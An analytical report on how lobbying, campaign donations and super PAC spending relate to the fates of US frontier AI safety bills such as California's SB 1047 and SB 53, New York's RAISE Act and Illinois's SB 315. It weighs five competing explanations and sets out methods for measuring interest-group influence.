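# Whether industry political spending has decided the fate of AI safety legislation

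## The bills, their fates and the kinds of political money

Since 2023, federal and state legislators in the US have proposed laws to govern the companies that build the most capable AI models. Some of those bills are now law. Others died, or passed only after their sponsors gave up some of their original demands. AI companies' lobbying grew over the same period. Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) reports that four years ago OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of the Claude models) and the chip designer Nvidia had no federal lobbyists. By the autumn of 2026, each was spending more than $1.5 million a quarter on lobbying.

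Many people connect the two developments. When Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed an AI safety law in July 2026, he said Washington had passed nothing similar because many there were "captive to special interests", the Springfield Business Journal reported. CalMatters' *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics* (2026) includes a milder claim from Sean McMorris of Common Cause California, an open-government group, who says money does not win every time but buys some influence even in defeat. Testing either claim requires knowing what the bills were, what happened to them and how political money moves.

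### What the bills ask of developers

A frontier AI safety bill places duties on the developers of the most capable AI models to prevent large-scale harm. California's SB 53, for example, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Legislators usually identify the most capable, or "frontier", models by the computing power used to train them. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the House of Representatives, covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

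Illinois's SB 315 illustrates the duties these bills impose. A covered developer must publish a safety and security framework, update it every year, and issue a transparency report before deploying a new or substantially changed model, according to ISACo's *Governor Pritzker Signs Artificial Intelligence Safety Legislation* (2026). It must report a safety incident within 72 hours, according to *Illinois advances AI safety bill with new oversight requirements* (2026). Employees who raise concerns get a confidential channel and legal protection. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also hire an independent auditor each year. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, and only the state attorney general can enforce the law, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*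 (2026). For a company just over the revenue line, the maximum fine is 0.6% of a year's revenue.

DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes the California and New York laws as very similar in scope and substance, apart from the audits. None of the three laws requires a developer to obtain a licence before releasing a model, and they rely mostly on disclosure.

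States have passed many other AI laws, covering chatbots, discrimination by automated decision systems, and the siting and electricity costs of data centres. These laws have different opponents (landlords, employers, electric utilities) and put duties on different businesses, so they are useful only as comparisons with the frontier bills.

### What became of them

The table gives the main outcomes up to 2 December 2026.

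| Date | Measure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 29 September 2024 | SB 1047, California | Passed the Assembly 49–15 and the Senate 29–9; Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it |
| 1 July 2025 | Moratorium on state AI laws, US Congress | The Senate voted 99–1 to strike it from a budget bill |
| 29 September 2025 | SB 53, California | Newsom signed it |
| 19 December 2025 | RAISE Act, New York | Governor Kathy Hochul signed it; amendments followed; in force January 2027 |
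| 6 July 2026 | SB 315, Illinois | Passed the Senate 52–5 and the House unanimously; Pritzker signed it; in force January 2027, audits from January 2028 |
| September 2026 | SB 813 and AB 1405, California | Newsom signed both |
| 2 December 2026 | US Congress | No frontier safety statute, and no statute overriding state AI laws |

The California Senate first passed SB 1047 by 32–1 on 21 May 2024, according to LegiScan's *Votes* (2024). By the final vote that summer, opposition in that chamber had grown from one senator to nine, but the legislature still passed the bill comfortably. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, then signed SB 53 a year later.

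The RAISE Act reached its present form through a chapter amendment. In this New York practice, the governor signs a bill on the understanding that the legislature will later pass changes she has agreed on with its sponsors. The text that takes effect in January therefore differs from the one the legislature first passed.

In Congress the fight has mostly been over preemption, meaning federal law that overrides state law. The moratorium would have barred states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. After the Senate rejected it, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 in December 2025, which set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and cut off certain broadband funds to states with "onerous" AI laws. Federal moves against state laws since then have been an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement, "none of them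 a statute" (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act would write frontier safety duties into federal law, but it has not passed. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, was still reworking it in November and may go ahead without her Republican partner. On 2 December, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) still described the states as acting without comprehensive federal legislation.

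The state laws affect a larger share of the American AI market than the number of states would suggest. Illinois legislators estimate that California, New York and Illinois make up roughly 40% of that market, Dougherty (2026) reported.

### Five routes for the money

Lobbying is paid, disclosed work to persuade officials about particular bills or decisions. Under federal law, a company that employs lobbyists files a quarterly report listing its total spending, the lobbyists' names, the bills and subjects they worked on, and the chambers or agencies they contacted. The company does not have to say which side it took, which members it met, or how much it spent on any one bill. In California, employers of lobbyists also report quarterly totals, but CalMatters (2025) found in its analysis of the 2024 filings that they do not have to disclose which offices or staff the lobbyists met, or which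 lobbyist worked on which bill. Adding companies' totals to those of trade groups can also count the same money twice, even when both are correct. In 2024, Google paid $7 million to the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, which then reported spending nearly $7.4 million itself.

Contributions go straight to a candidate or a party. Federal law bars corporations from giving to federal candidates from their own treasuries, but a corporation may run a political action committee (PAC) that collects donations from its employees and passes them on within limits. California lets companies give directly, up to a cap. In August 2025 Meta gave up to $5,900 each to 20 sitting state legislators of both parties, and $150,000 to the California Democratic Party. Committees must publish the names of all but their small donors, so contributions are the most visible kind of political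 money, but the caps usually make them a minor one.

An independent expenditure is election spending for or against a candidate that is not coordinated with any candidate, and it has no cap. At the federal level, the usual vehicle is the super PAC, a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums this way. Super PACs must report their donors to the Federal Election Commission, but on a fixed calendar, so a group that raises its money late can run advertisements before voters learn who paid for them. If a named donor is another organisation, public records may not show who funded that organisation. California has its own committees for independent expenditures. Meta put $20 million into one in July 2025 to support candidates who favour fewer AI regulations, and Meta and Google each gave $5 million to another, California Leads.

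The public record of who gave political money most often ends at a nonprofit. A "social welfare" organisation may lobby without limit and may campaign so long as elections are not its main activity, and federal rules don't require it to publish its donors. Both sides of the AI debate can use this route. Arab 48's *شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي تضخ ملايين الدولارات للتأثير في انتخابات الكونغرس الأميركي* (2026), which relays an investigation by The Intercept, describes two rival super PAC networks: Leading the Future, backed by OpenAI's president and investors in the company, and Public First, which wants stricter rules and is backed by people at Anthropic. Anthropic also set aside millions of dollars for a nonprofit tied to Public First, on condition that none of it went to election work. Outsiders can do little to check whether such a condition is met, and a gift that covers an organisation's other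 costs can free money for campaigning.

Finally, a company can give to a charity because a politician asked it to, which California calls a behested payment. These payments have no limit, but officials must report the larger ones. Meta made 34 of them in 2025, worth $1,245,000 in total, at the request of Newsom and legislators of both parties. Google made one, of $10,000, at the request of Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53. A spokesman for Newsom told CalMatters that the payments go to independent nonprofits and do not influence state decisions. The public record can show that an official asked and a company paid, but not what either expected from the payment.

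### How much money

California offers the clearest picture because CalMatters counted several of these routes together. AI and cryptocurrency companies put more than $39 million into state politics in 2025, nearly $30 million of it from Meta. Meta put over $25 million into 44 political committees and spent at least $4.6 million on lobbying. OpenAI and Anthropic, the developers named most often in the safety debate, spent far less on state lobbying, at just over $155,000 and just over $200,000 respectively.

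The technology companies' $39 million was about as much as the oil and gas industry spent. That industry, historically among the largest spenders in Sacramento, put almost $34 million into lobbying and $5.3 million into campaigns. Jim Ross, a consultant who has worked on more than 100 campaigns in the state, told CalMatters that the technology companies' total was "not a huge amount of money" by the standards of statewide politics. The total also includes companies such as Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange with its own reasons to court legislators, and much of Meta's share, intended for the 2026 elections, was still unspent at the end of the year.

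Google spent about $10 million on California lobbying in 2024, more than in the previous 20 years combined. It spent most of that in the third quarter, when SB 1047 was nearing its final votes. This is the most suggestive sum in the California record, but Google was also fighting a bill to make technology companies fund journalism, and the filings do not show how much it spent on each.

Every federal total has the same problem. No federal filing breaks a company's spending down by subject, so any figure for AI alone has to be either an estimate or a sum of budgets that cover much else. Issue One counted $41.8 million in lobbying by 11 large technology, social media and AI companies and their trade associations in the first half of 2026, about 10% more than a year before. Meta spent the most, and it led the big technology firms again in the third quarter with $5.9 million, as Gold reported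 in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). These are whole lobbying budgets, which pay for work on AI but also on subjects such as content moderation, digital taxes, trade, privacy and online safety, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025). Annual figures also differ because analysts include different companies. For 2025, Issue One's *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack Up Victories* gives $71 million for eight firms, while Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026) puts "AI lobbying" at a record $130 million.

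Spending by the specialist AI companies is a closer measure of lobbying on AI safety legislation. Anthropic spent $1.6 million in the first quarter of 2026 and OpenAI $1 million, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). Adding the next two quarters brings the January to September totals to about $5.7 million for Anthropic and $3.7 million for OpenAI. These totals also include lobbying on other issues. Anthropic's third-quarter filing covers child safety online, chip exports and who pays for data centres' electricity, and OpenAI lobbied on copyright, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026), which cites The Verge.

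*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the watchdog Project On Government Oversight (POGO), gives a widely repeated figure of about $7.5 million for what OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent in the third quarter. Their own filings add up to $5.79 million, which is the safer figure. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) attributes the gap to Nvidia's different accounting method, but that only makes the three companies' figures hard to compare and cannot raise their total. Perhaps POGO also included reports from the outside firms these companies hire, which would count some money twice.

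Lobbying totals don't show whether the money was spent for or against regulation. POGO quotes Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, saying that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", but notes that some of the companies favour more oversight. Anthropic's support for Public First shows that "all" is wrong, and Anthropic has outspent OpenAI on federal lobbying in every quarter of 2026 so far.

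### Three meanings of "decided"

The claim that money decided a bill can mean, first, that it determined whether the bill became law, which is the outcome the table records. Even this outcome is not straightforward to score. When CalMatters calculated how often lobbying succeeds in California, it counted a win for a bill's opponents only if the bill failed in the legislature. By that rule, every company that fought SB 1047 lost because the bill passed both houses, even though the governor then vetoed it, as the companies wanted.

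Money can also decide what a law says. Amendments may keep a bill alive but remove or weaken its duties, penalties or scope, which this report calls dilution. Colorado's law on AI discrimination is a comparison case. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement for the 2024 act in May 2026, so the state still has an AI law, but the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, said the new version removes "many important safety and testing requirements". A count of signed bills would treat both versions as successes for regulation.

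The last possibility is that money decides whether a bill is introduced or comes to a vote. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, withdrew his bill on safety protocols, incident reports and whistleblowers in 2026 and plans to bring it back next session. Catherine Bracy, whose nonprofit TechEquity campaigns for AI regulation, told CalMatters that legislators who have never been a target still "see that war chest" and worry about how it might be used against them in a future election. She named no bill that went unwritten for this reason, and such bills are hard to find because, unlike withdrawn ones, they leave no public record. Legislators have not avoided AI in general. The Computer & Communications Industry Association counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. But that count covers AI bills of every kind and does not include frontier safety bills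 that legislators considered and dropped.

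## Five answers to what decided the bills

The argument over what decides AI safety bills took shape after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. The bill would have required developers of models costing more than $100 million to train to write and follow safety protocols, take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, and be able to shut their models down. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, went through the veto message line by line and did not believe its main argument. He proposed instead that Newsom was worried about the bill's effect on the industry, that the industry had lobbied him successfully, that he was serving his presidential ambitions, or some combination of these.

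All three explanations have defenders. The 2026 elections led others to credit voters, and some opponents of regulation say the money that mattered came from its supporters. Several people hold more than one of these views, or different views about different fights.

### Industry money

Teri Olle, director of Economic Security California Action, which co-sponsored SB 1047, said the veto demonstrated "the enduring power and influence of the deep pocketed tech industry", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills*. She added that most Californians want their leaders to put AI safety first and do not trust companies to do so on their own. Her argument starts from the mismatch between public opinion and the veto. The public and both houses of the legislature favoured the bill, so its opponents only had to persuade Governor Newsom.

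Jacobin's *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* calls the veto "the result of a tech industry pressure campaign." It argues that AI companies opposed SB 1047 because the bill would have used liability to enforce its rules, and they do not want to pay for harm their models cause. Industry insiders could not say this openly, according to the article, so they raised other objections, often to versions of the bill that did not exist. If that is right, the criticisms of the bill's design were part of the campaign and cannot count as a separate reason for the veto.

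According to Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*, Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that led the campaign against the bill, had hired Newsom's confidant Jason Kinney as a lobbyist. Ron Conway, a major Democratic donor with stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and the French developer Mistral, reportedly lobbied hard too. Google had given money to three of the members of Congress who spoke against the bill. In the article's account, Newsom, with a presidential run in mind, "evidently found alienating these power brokers too politically costly".

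The blog Astral Codex Ten, relying on anonymous sources among supporters of SB 1047, traces the bill's defeat to 2021, when Newsom faced a recall election. Conway gave $200,000 to the campaign to keep him in office and helped organise other technology donors. The blog argues that the bill's supporters lost because their opponents had been "optimizing for political clout for decades" and the AI safety movement had not existed that long. This version of the argument is hard to check against lobbying records because a 2021 donation was not about any particular bill in 2024.

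People who think industry money decided the bills after the veto point mainly to elections. Alex Bores, the New York legislator who wrote the RAISE Act, lost a Democratic primary for Congress in June 2026 after a super PAC funded mostly by Leading the Future spent over $8 million against him. He blamed AI "oligarchs", according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Saurav Ghosh of the Campaign Legal Center, which works on campaign finance, told the same outlet that the spending was "absolutely working" and would bring results once the new Congress took office.

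Sacha Haworth, who runs the Tech Oversight Project, thinks political money also influences legislators it has never targeted, as Catherine Bracy thinks it does in California. Haworth told WIRED that the network wanted to "intimidate" lawmakers "into not sticking their necks out on AI safety", according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. On her account, a super PAC can achieve this even if it loses a race.

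If money decided these fights, a bill's chances would fall as spending against it rose, regardless of its support in polls. Amendments would match the companies' requests more closely than those of critics with nothing at stake. Most bills that became law would first have been weakened until the companies could accept them. And a governor with Newsom's ambitions, running the same economy and hearing the same arguments, would have signed SB 1047 if no one had lobbied him.

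### Voters

Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who co-founded the pro-regulation network Public First, celebrated "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts" after the November elections, NDTV Profit reported. Alex Jacquez of Groundwork Collective, a progressive advocacy group, said legislators would now resist the industry's money because they would be "much more frightened of being on the wrong side of voters" than of pro-AI spending.

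Some Republicans also thought voters had turned against the industry. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, reported that Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist for technology and telecoms clients, said her party's message about beating China in AI was "incredibly unpopular". A few days before the vote, Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, had described AI super PACs changing tactics in response to a bipartisan backlash. In Florida, Leading the Future spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor, but he later backed state AI rules that its funders opposed. If Jacquez's argument is right, we should expect politicians to accept the industry's help and then side with the public, as Donalds did.

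Bores belongs in this group as well as the previous one. On election night in November he told Miller and colleagues that allying with "the worst parts of the AI industry is just kryptonite for a campaign". The two views are compatible if spending can win a race and make voters resent it in the process. Bores suggested something like this when he told The Intercept that the spending against him "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

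Those who think voters hold the real power can also cite Leading the Future's advertising as a sign that the industry's money works only when the public is thinking about something other than AI. The group planned to run ads on issues such as economic opportunity and immigration, even if that meant not mentioning AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). The crypto industry had used the same approach in 2024.

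SB 1047 is a hard case for people who think voters decided the bills, because it was popular and still failed. In a poll with wording agreed on by the pollster and Dean Ball, a critic of the bill, 62% of respondents supported the bill and 25% opposed it. Those who credit voters explain the failure by salience, meaning how much attention voters and the press pay to an issue. Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, conceded that most voters had not thought much about it. Ball suspected that Newsom announced the veto during a San Francisco 49ers football game so that fewer people would notice. Mowshowitz agreed that Newsom wanted a quiet veto, and thought this was because the bill was popular.

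Only this view implies that the same amount of money should buy less as public attention grows. Companies should do well in committee negotiations and late amendments, and badly in recorded votes and well-covered races. An official who vetoed one safety bill might sign a similar one after a frightening AI incident, even if lobbying budgets had not changed. If money or economic dependence decided the outcome, more press coverage would make little difference.

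### Ambition, office and party

Politicians may also have had reasons of their own that came from neither donors nor voters. Fewer people are committed to this explanation, and those who raise it tend to be tentative. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, discussed the veto with two colleagues a few days afterwards in *Gavin Newsom Vetos a Controversial AI Safety Bill* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and colleagues, 2024). He said he could not tell from Newsom's message why the governor had vetoed the bill. "[H]e has national ambitions and maybe he thought this was the right play", Rozenshtein said, then added that he had no idea. Mowshowitz allowed that the governor might have made a political calculation and done "what he thought was best for Gavin Newsom".

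Rivalry between politicians is another possible motive. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, opposed SB 1047 while its author, Senator Wiener, was considering a run for her San Francisco seat. Her daughter Christine was also a possible candidate. Astral Codex Ten reports insiders' claims that Pelosi was waging a "shadow campaign" against Wiener, and raises the possibility that she wanted to deny him a victory. Pelosi rejected the idea, saying in an interview that the bill had "nothing to do with elections", according to KQED's *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom's Desk as 'Ill-Informed'*. Mowshowitz says "we can't know" whether there is truth to speculation that powerful people did not want Wiener to have a big win.

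The best support for this view is that the bill's opponents gave inconsistent reasons. Newsom objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest models. Pelosi then thanked him for protecting "small entrepreneurs and academia", although a law that also covered smaller models would burden those groups. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, observed that California Democrats did not seem to be "trying particularly hard to coordinate" on a principle. One would expect such contradictions if politicians had made up their minds first and looked for reasons later.

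The same reasoning applies to officials' interest in the powers of their office. Fortune (2024) reported that on the day Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he proposed having a group of researchers work out guardrails for future legislation. The group would be led by Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed the bill. The legislature had written SB 1047, but the governor was now choosing the people who would shape later legislation. Similarly, preemption takes power from state legislators, which gives them a reason to oppose it regardless of who is funding the campaign.

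Party affiliation can work in the same way. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who run the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, contributed $116 million in the 2026 elections, mainly to Republicans, according to Miller and colleagues. That gave Democrats a partisan reason to attack the industry. Greg Casar, who chairs the progressive caucus in the House, said the new Democratic majority must protect Americans from "AI billionaires".

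If this explanation is right, decisions on bills should follow events in politicians' careers. The same governor should treat similar bills differently as his prospects change, even if lobbying and public opinion stay the same. Who sponsors a bill and who would get credit for it should also matter. An official about to retire should behave differently from one seeking higher office.

Ambition and money are easy to confuse as explanations for Newsom's veto, because presidential candidates need donors. Transformer's account combines the two. Ambition is a separate explanation only if Newsom would have vetoed the bill even without donors to please.

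### Economic dependence and the arguments

Two further explanations are that officials feared damaging an industry their state relies on, and that they thought the bills were badly designed. These are easily confused, but under either one the outcome could have been the same if no company had spent anything.

Newsom (2024) pointed out near the start of *SB 1047 Veto Message* that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Two weeks earlier, at a conference run by the software company Salesforce, he had said, "I want to maintain our dominance. I want to maintain our innovation." He also spoke of a "deep sense of responsibility" to address the more extreme concerns about AI. Todd O'Boyle of Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, denied that Newsom was too close to the industry. He told the Los Angeles Times that the governor understood that a healthy technology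 sector was "critical to paying for California's social safety net".

Political scientists call this kind of influence structural power. A business has it, whether or not it lobbies, because officials depend on its jobs, investment and taxes. O'Boyle represents companies that do lobby, but his point would apply even to a governor who never spoke with those companies.

In his message, Newsom objected to the bill's design. He argued that the cost and computing power needed to train a model are poor guides to its danger. A small specialised model might prove as harmful as a large one, so a law aimed only at the largest could give the public "a false sense of security". He also wrote that the bill would apply strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model, without considering where a system is used or whether it makes critical decisions or handles sensitive data. He said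 he supported safety protocols and did not want to wait for a catastrophe, but wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do.

Li (2024) had made a different case in August, in *'The Godmother of AI' says California's well-intended AI bill will harm*. She objected first that the bill would hold the original developer responsible when somebody else misused a model. No developer can foresee every use, she argued, so developers would become defensive. She then objected to the shutdown requirement, which she called a "kill switch", because programmers would hesitate to build on a model that someone might turn off. That, she said, would hurt open-source development, in which companies release models for anyone to download and modify, and universities, whose researchers and students depend on those models. Li also thought the bill did nothing about existing harms such as bias and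 deepfakes. She offered to help Wiener write a better bill.

Ball, then a researcher at the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, had been making related objections since the spring. In Marginal Revolution's *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill (from my email)* (2024), he argued that a general-purpose tool can do harm in countless ways and that it is hard to say when a model has been "used" for a crime. He asked whether it would count if someone used GPT-4 to write a phishing email to a water treatment plant. In the conversation with Rozenshtein, he added that nobody knew what "reasonable care" meant for such a new technology, or what it would take for a model to have "materially enabled" a disaster. He also gave some support to Newsom's point about small models, noting that OpenAI's o1 models, released two weeks before the veto, did better than any others on many tests but would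 probably not have been large enough for the bill to cover.

Pelosi called the bill "more harmful than helpful", according to Silicon Republic's *Nancy Pelosi latest to oppose California AI safety bill* (2024). Ball later wrote that it had been "biting off more than it could chew", as quoted by the Alexander Hamilton Institute. People who wanted regulation made a milder version of this criticism. Kohler and Klaus (2024), in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, think the bill attracted so much hostility partly because its first draft included penalties for perjury and unfamiliar legal language that could have affected open models.

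Those who blame industry money distrust the people who made these arguments. Li's start-up, World Labs, had raised $230 million from investors including Andreessen Horowitz. But a financial interest doesn't make an argument wrong, and even a wrong argument can persuade an official, so this explanation depends on whether the arguments changed anyone's decision.

The dependence and design explanations lead to different predictions. If officials were protecting an industry, they should resist any bill that would cost it much, however well written, and states with few AI companies should pass stricter laws than California, even where the companies lobby just as hard. If officials objected to the design, a better-designed bill should pass. Ball thought that transparency rules, audits of safety plans and whistleblower protections might each succeed if legislators took them out of SB 1047 and proposed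 them separately, which would come close to a test. A governor who had rejected SB 1047 because of its design should sign such a bill even if the companies still opposed it.

### Money for regulation

People who give the remaining answer accept that money matters but dispute whose money it was. The best known is David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it was bending the rules to its own advantage. He also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

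A month later Sacks widened the charge to what he called the "Doomer Industrial Complex", a network of groups funded by a few rich donors. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) sets out Sacks's case. He relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a writer on technology culture who has mapped hundreds of groups that want strict rules or a halt to advanced AI. She traces much of their money to donors connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The donors include the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the crypto exchange FTX. By her count, these donors have put more than $1 billion into studying or reducing the risk that AI could destroy humanity, including both research and advocacy.

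Sacks argued that the donors had swayed public opinion with their money. He cited a survey in which 83% of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States, and attributed the difference to "propaganda money". Opponents of SB 1047 had made a similar complaint. The newsletter From the New World warned that California could fall to "an extreme ideology" funded by Bankman-Fried and Moskovitz. Jesse Hunt, the spokesman for Leading the Future, has spoken of "extreme ideological gatekeepers".

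In 2023, before legislators had introduced any of these bills, Andreessen said that bad-faith actors had taken over sincere calls for AI regulation to shape the rules in their own favour, Fortune (2023) reported. He called them bootleggers, after the smugglers who profited when Prohibition banned alcohol. Sacks's attack on Anthropic follows the same logic, since a company that already meets a standard gains when the law imposes it on competitors. The complaint about charitable donors is different because nobody accuses them of wanting to sell AI models.

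Some supporters of regulation agree that their side has become rich but see nothing sinister in that. Hashim and Irwin (2026) wrote in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that safety PACs had "emerged as a major funding force" by October 2026, while Leading the Future had reported no new donations for the quarter. Public First says it spent more than $63 million on the elections, compared with at least $54 million from Leading the Future. It lost the Bores primary despite spending almost twice as much as Leading the Future there.

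The accused donors dispute this account. Open Philanthropy, through which Moskovitz gives, told Fortune that it supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on AI's risks and also values AI's benefits. When Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First in February 2026, it said that "vast resources" had gone to organisations opposing AI safety efforts. *AI's bitter rivalry heads to Washington* (Pigman, 2026) reports that Public First was the poorer of the two networks at the time.

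One modest claim is that the two sides' money cancels out. If so, results should follow the gap between their spending, and industry spending alone should predict little. Sacks makes the stronger claim that money for regulation created both the bills and the public's anxiety. If he is right, safety bills should appear mainly where pro-regulation donors pay for advocacy, and public concern should rise after their campaigns and concentrate on the dangers they talk about.

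### Where the answers part

The five answers disagree about matters of fact, and six of these disputes run through the history of the bills.

The sharpest dispute is over whether Newsom would have vetoed SB 1047 without any lobbying. The accounts by Olle, Jacobin and Transformer imply that he would not have. Anyone who attributes the veto to ambition, economic dependence or the bill's design has to say that he would have. Newsom's description of how he decides suits both sides. Days before the veto, he said that on rare bills like this "it depends on who the last person on the call was". To the bill's supporters, this sounds like an admission that access decides, but Newsom finished the sentence by saying that it came down to "how persuasive they are".

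Wiener amended SB 1047 substantially in August 2024, but it is unclear how much of this was due to companies. Anthropic had asked for changes as a condition of its support, and Ball regards a letter from the company as a pivotal moment. Kevin Frazier, a law professor who took part in the same discussion, was troubled by the "outsized role" that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had played in shaping the text. Wiener told KQED that he had also listened to academics, start-ups and safety groups, and that he made the changes largely to improve the bill's chances with legislators and the governor, at a time when the state had a large budget deficit. The same amendment might therefore be a concession to a company, a response to fair criticism or an attempt to satisfy Newsom. Anthropic is also hard to classify, because the bill would have regulated it and it has since become a major funder of the campaign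 for regulation.

Fear that companies would leave California can explain the veto only if Newsom took that threat seriously, though he might have feared slower growth even if he did not. Fortune (2024) reported that Wiener called the threat a "tired argument" because the bill would cover anyone selling to Californians, wherever their headquarters were. Mowshowitz found no major movement in the big AI companies' share prices, either on the day the veto became much more likely or on the first day of trading after the veto. Those prices are evidence of what investors believed about the bill, but officials may have believed something else.

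In Congress, the dispute is over whether blocking a bill takes money. A federal law needs both houses and must survive a possible presidential veto, so opponents have several chances to stop it. Hunt made the point himself after the elections: "AI regulation cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate." If inaction is the normal result, the absence of a federal safety law is weak evidence that industry money prevented one. The industry faces the same obstacles when it wants something new from Congress, such as preemption. People who credit money therefore have to show that lobbying stopped a safety bill that would otherwise have passed.

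Haworth and Jacquez disagree about whether election spending frightened legislators. In the general election campaign, only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested races, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of an analysis by The Intercept. Jacquez could say that the industry retreated because its support had become a liability, while Haworth could reply that the industry had already made its threat in the primaries. Votes and withdrawn bills would be better evidence than election results, particularly if legislators changed course soon after the advertisements ran. Nobody can check Ghosh's prediction about the new Congress until it starts work in January 2027.

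Finally, people disagree about whether public support changed any outcome. Carson and Jacquez think it did or soon will, while Olle complains that it did not in the case of SB 1047. Sacks believes donors manufactured the public's fears, so he would see even a victory for voters as a victory for money. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, replied in Fortune that most people's fears about AI are "not the ones the billionaires talk about" but fears of cheating, bias and losing their jobs.

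## How anyone could tell whether money decided a bill

Any claim that money decided a bill depends on what would have happened without the money. For SB 1047, the question is whether Newsom would still have vetoed the bill without any lobbying. *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür 2008) uses the usual political science definition of influence, which is an actor's ability to shape a decision in line with what it wants. By that definition, the influence of industry money on a bill is the difference between what happened to the bill and what would have happened had the industry not spent the money.

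Lobbying either changes whether a bill becomes law or it doesn't, so it decided the veto only if Newsom would otherwise have signed. Its effect on a bill's contents can be partial, since lobbyists might get one duty removed and fail to change the others.

Anyone making this comparison has to specify which kinds of influence they are removing. Removing lobbyists and donations would leave the companies' structural power in place. It also matters whose spending stops, since a bill's prospects could be quite different if only Andreessen Horowitz stopped spending than if Anthropic and the safety donors stopped as well.

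### Why spending totals are weak evidence

*Advancing the Empirical Research on Lobbying* (de Figueiredo and Richter, 2013) reports a growing consensus that interest groups lobby their allies and undecided legislators, and leave firm opponents alone. If donors choose recipients the same way, a legislator who takes a company's money and then votes as it wants may have received the money because of views she already held.

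Spending also rises with the stakes, as de Figueiredo and Richter found across many issues. A company has little reason to spend heavily on a bill that is certain to fail, so companies tend to spend more on important bills whose outcome is uncertain. Some of those bills will fail no matter how much anyone spends. Google's record lobbying as SB 1047 neared its final votes would be expected whether or not the lobbying worked.

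When both sides spend, each side's influence can hide the other's. Dür points out that a group that gets nothing it asked for may still have prevented something worse. Two equally strong campaigns might leave a bill unchanged, and an observer could conclude that neither had any influence, even though the bill would have changed if only one side had campaigned.

An industry can also influence policy without any spending that could be counted. Dür gives the example of the European Commission, which probably anticipates how farm lobbies will react before it proposes any change to agricultural policy, so the lobbies have little to fight. Catherine Bracy makes a similar claim about California, where she says legislators think about the industry's war chest before they write a bill. But some lobbying isn't really meant to change policy. Dür, citing the political scientist David Lowery among others,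 notes that groups also lobby to attract new members or keep existing ones happy, so a trade association might campaign hard against a bill it expects to pass.

### Comparing the law with what each side wanted

Researchers have several ways to estimate what would have happened to a bill without the money, and the choice of method can affect the answer. Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) describes two major American studies that measured influence differently and reached different conclusions.

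One method, preference attainment, compares the final law with what each side asked for. The researcher splits a bill into separate issues, records each group's preferred outcome on each, and measures how far the final text is from it. A better version also uses the starting point. Gerald Schneider and Konstantin Baltz, whose work Dür reviews, calculated influence on governments' positions as:

influence = |group's ideal − initial position| − |group's ideal − final position|

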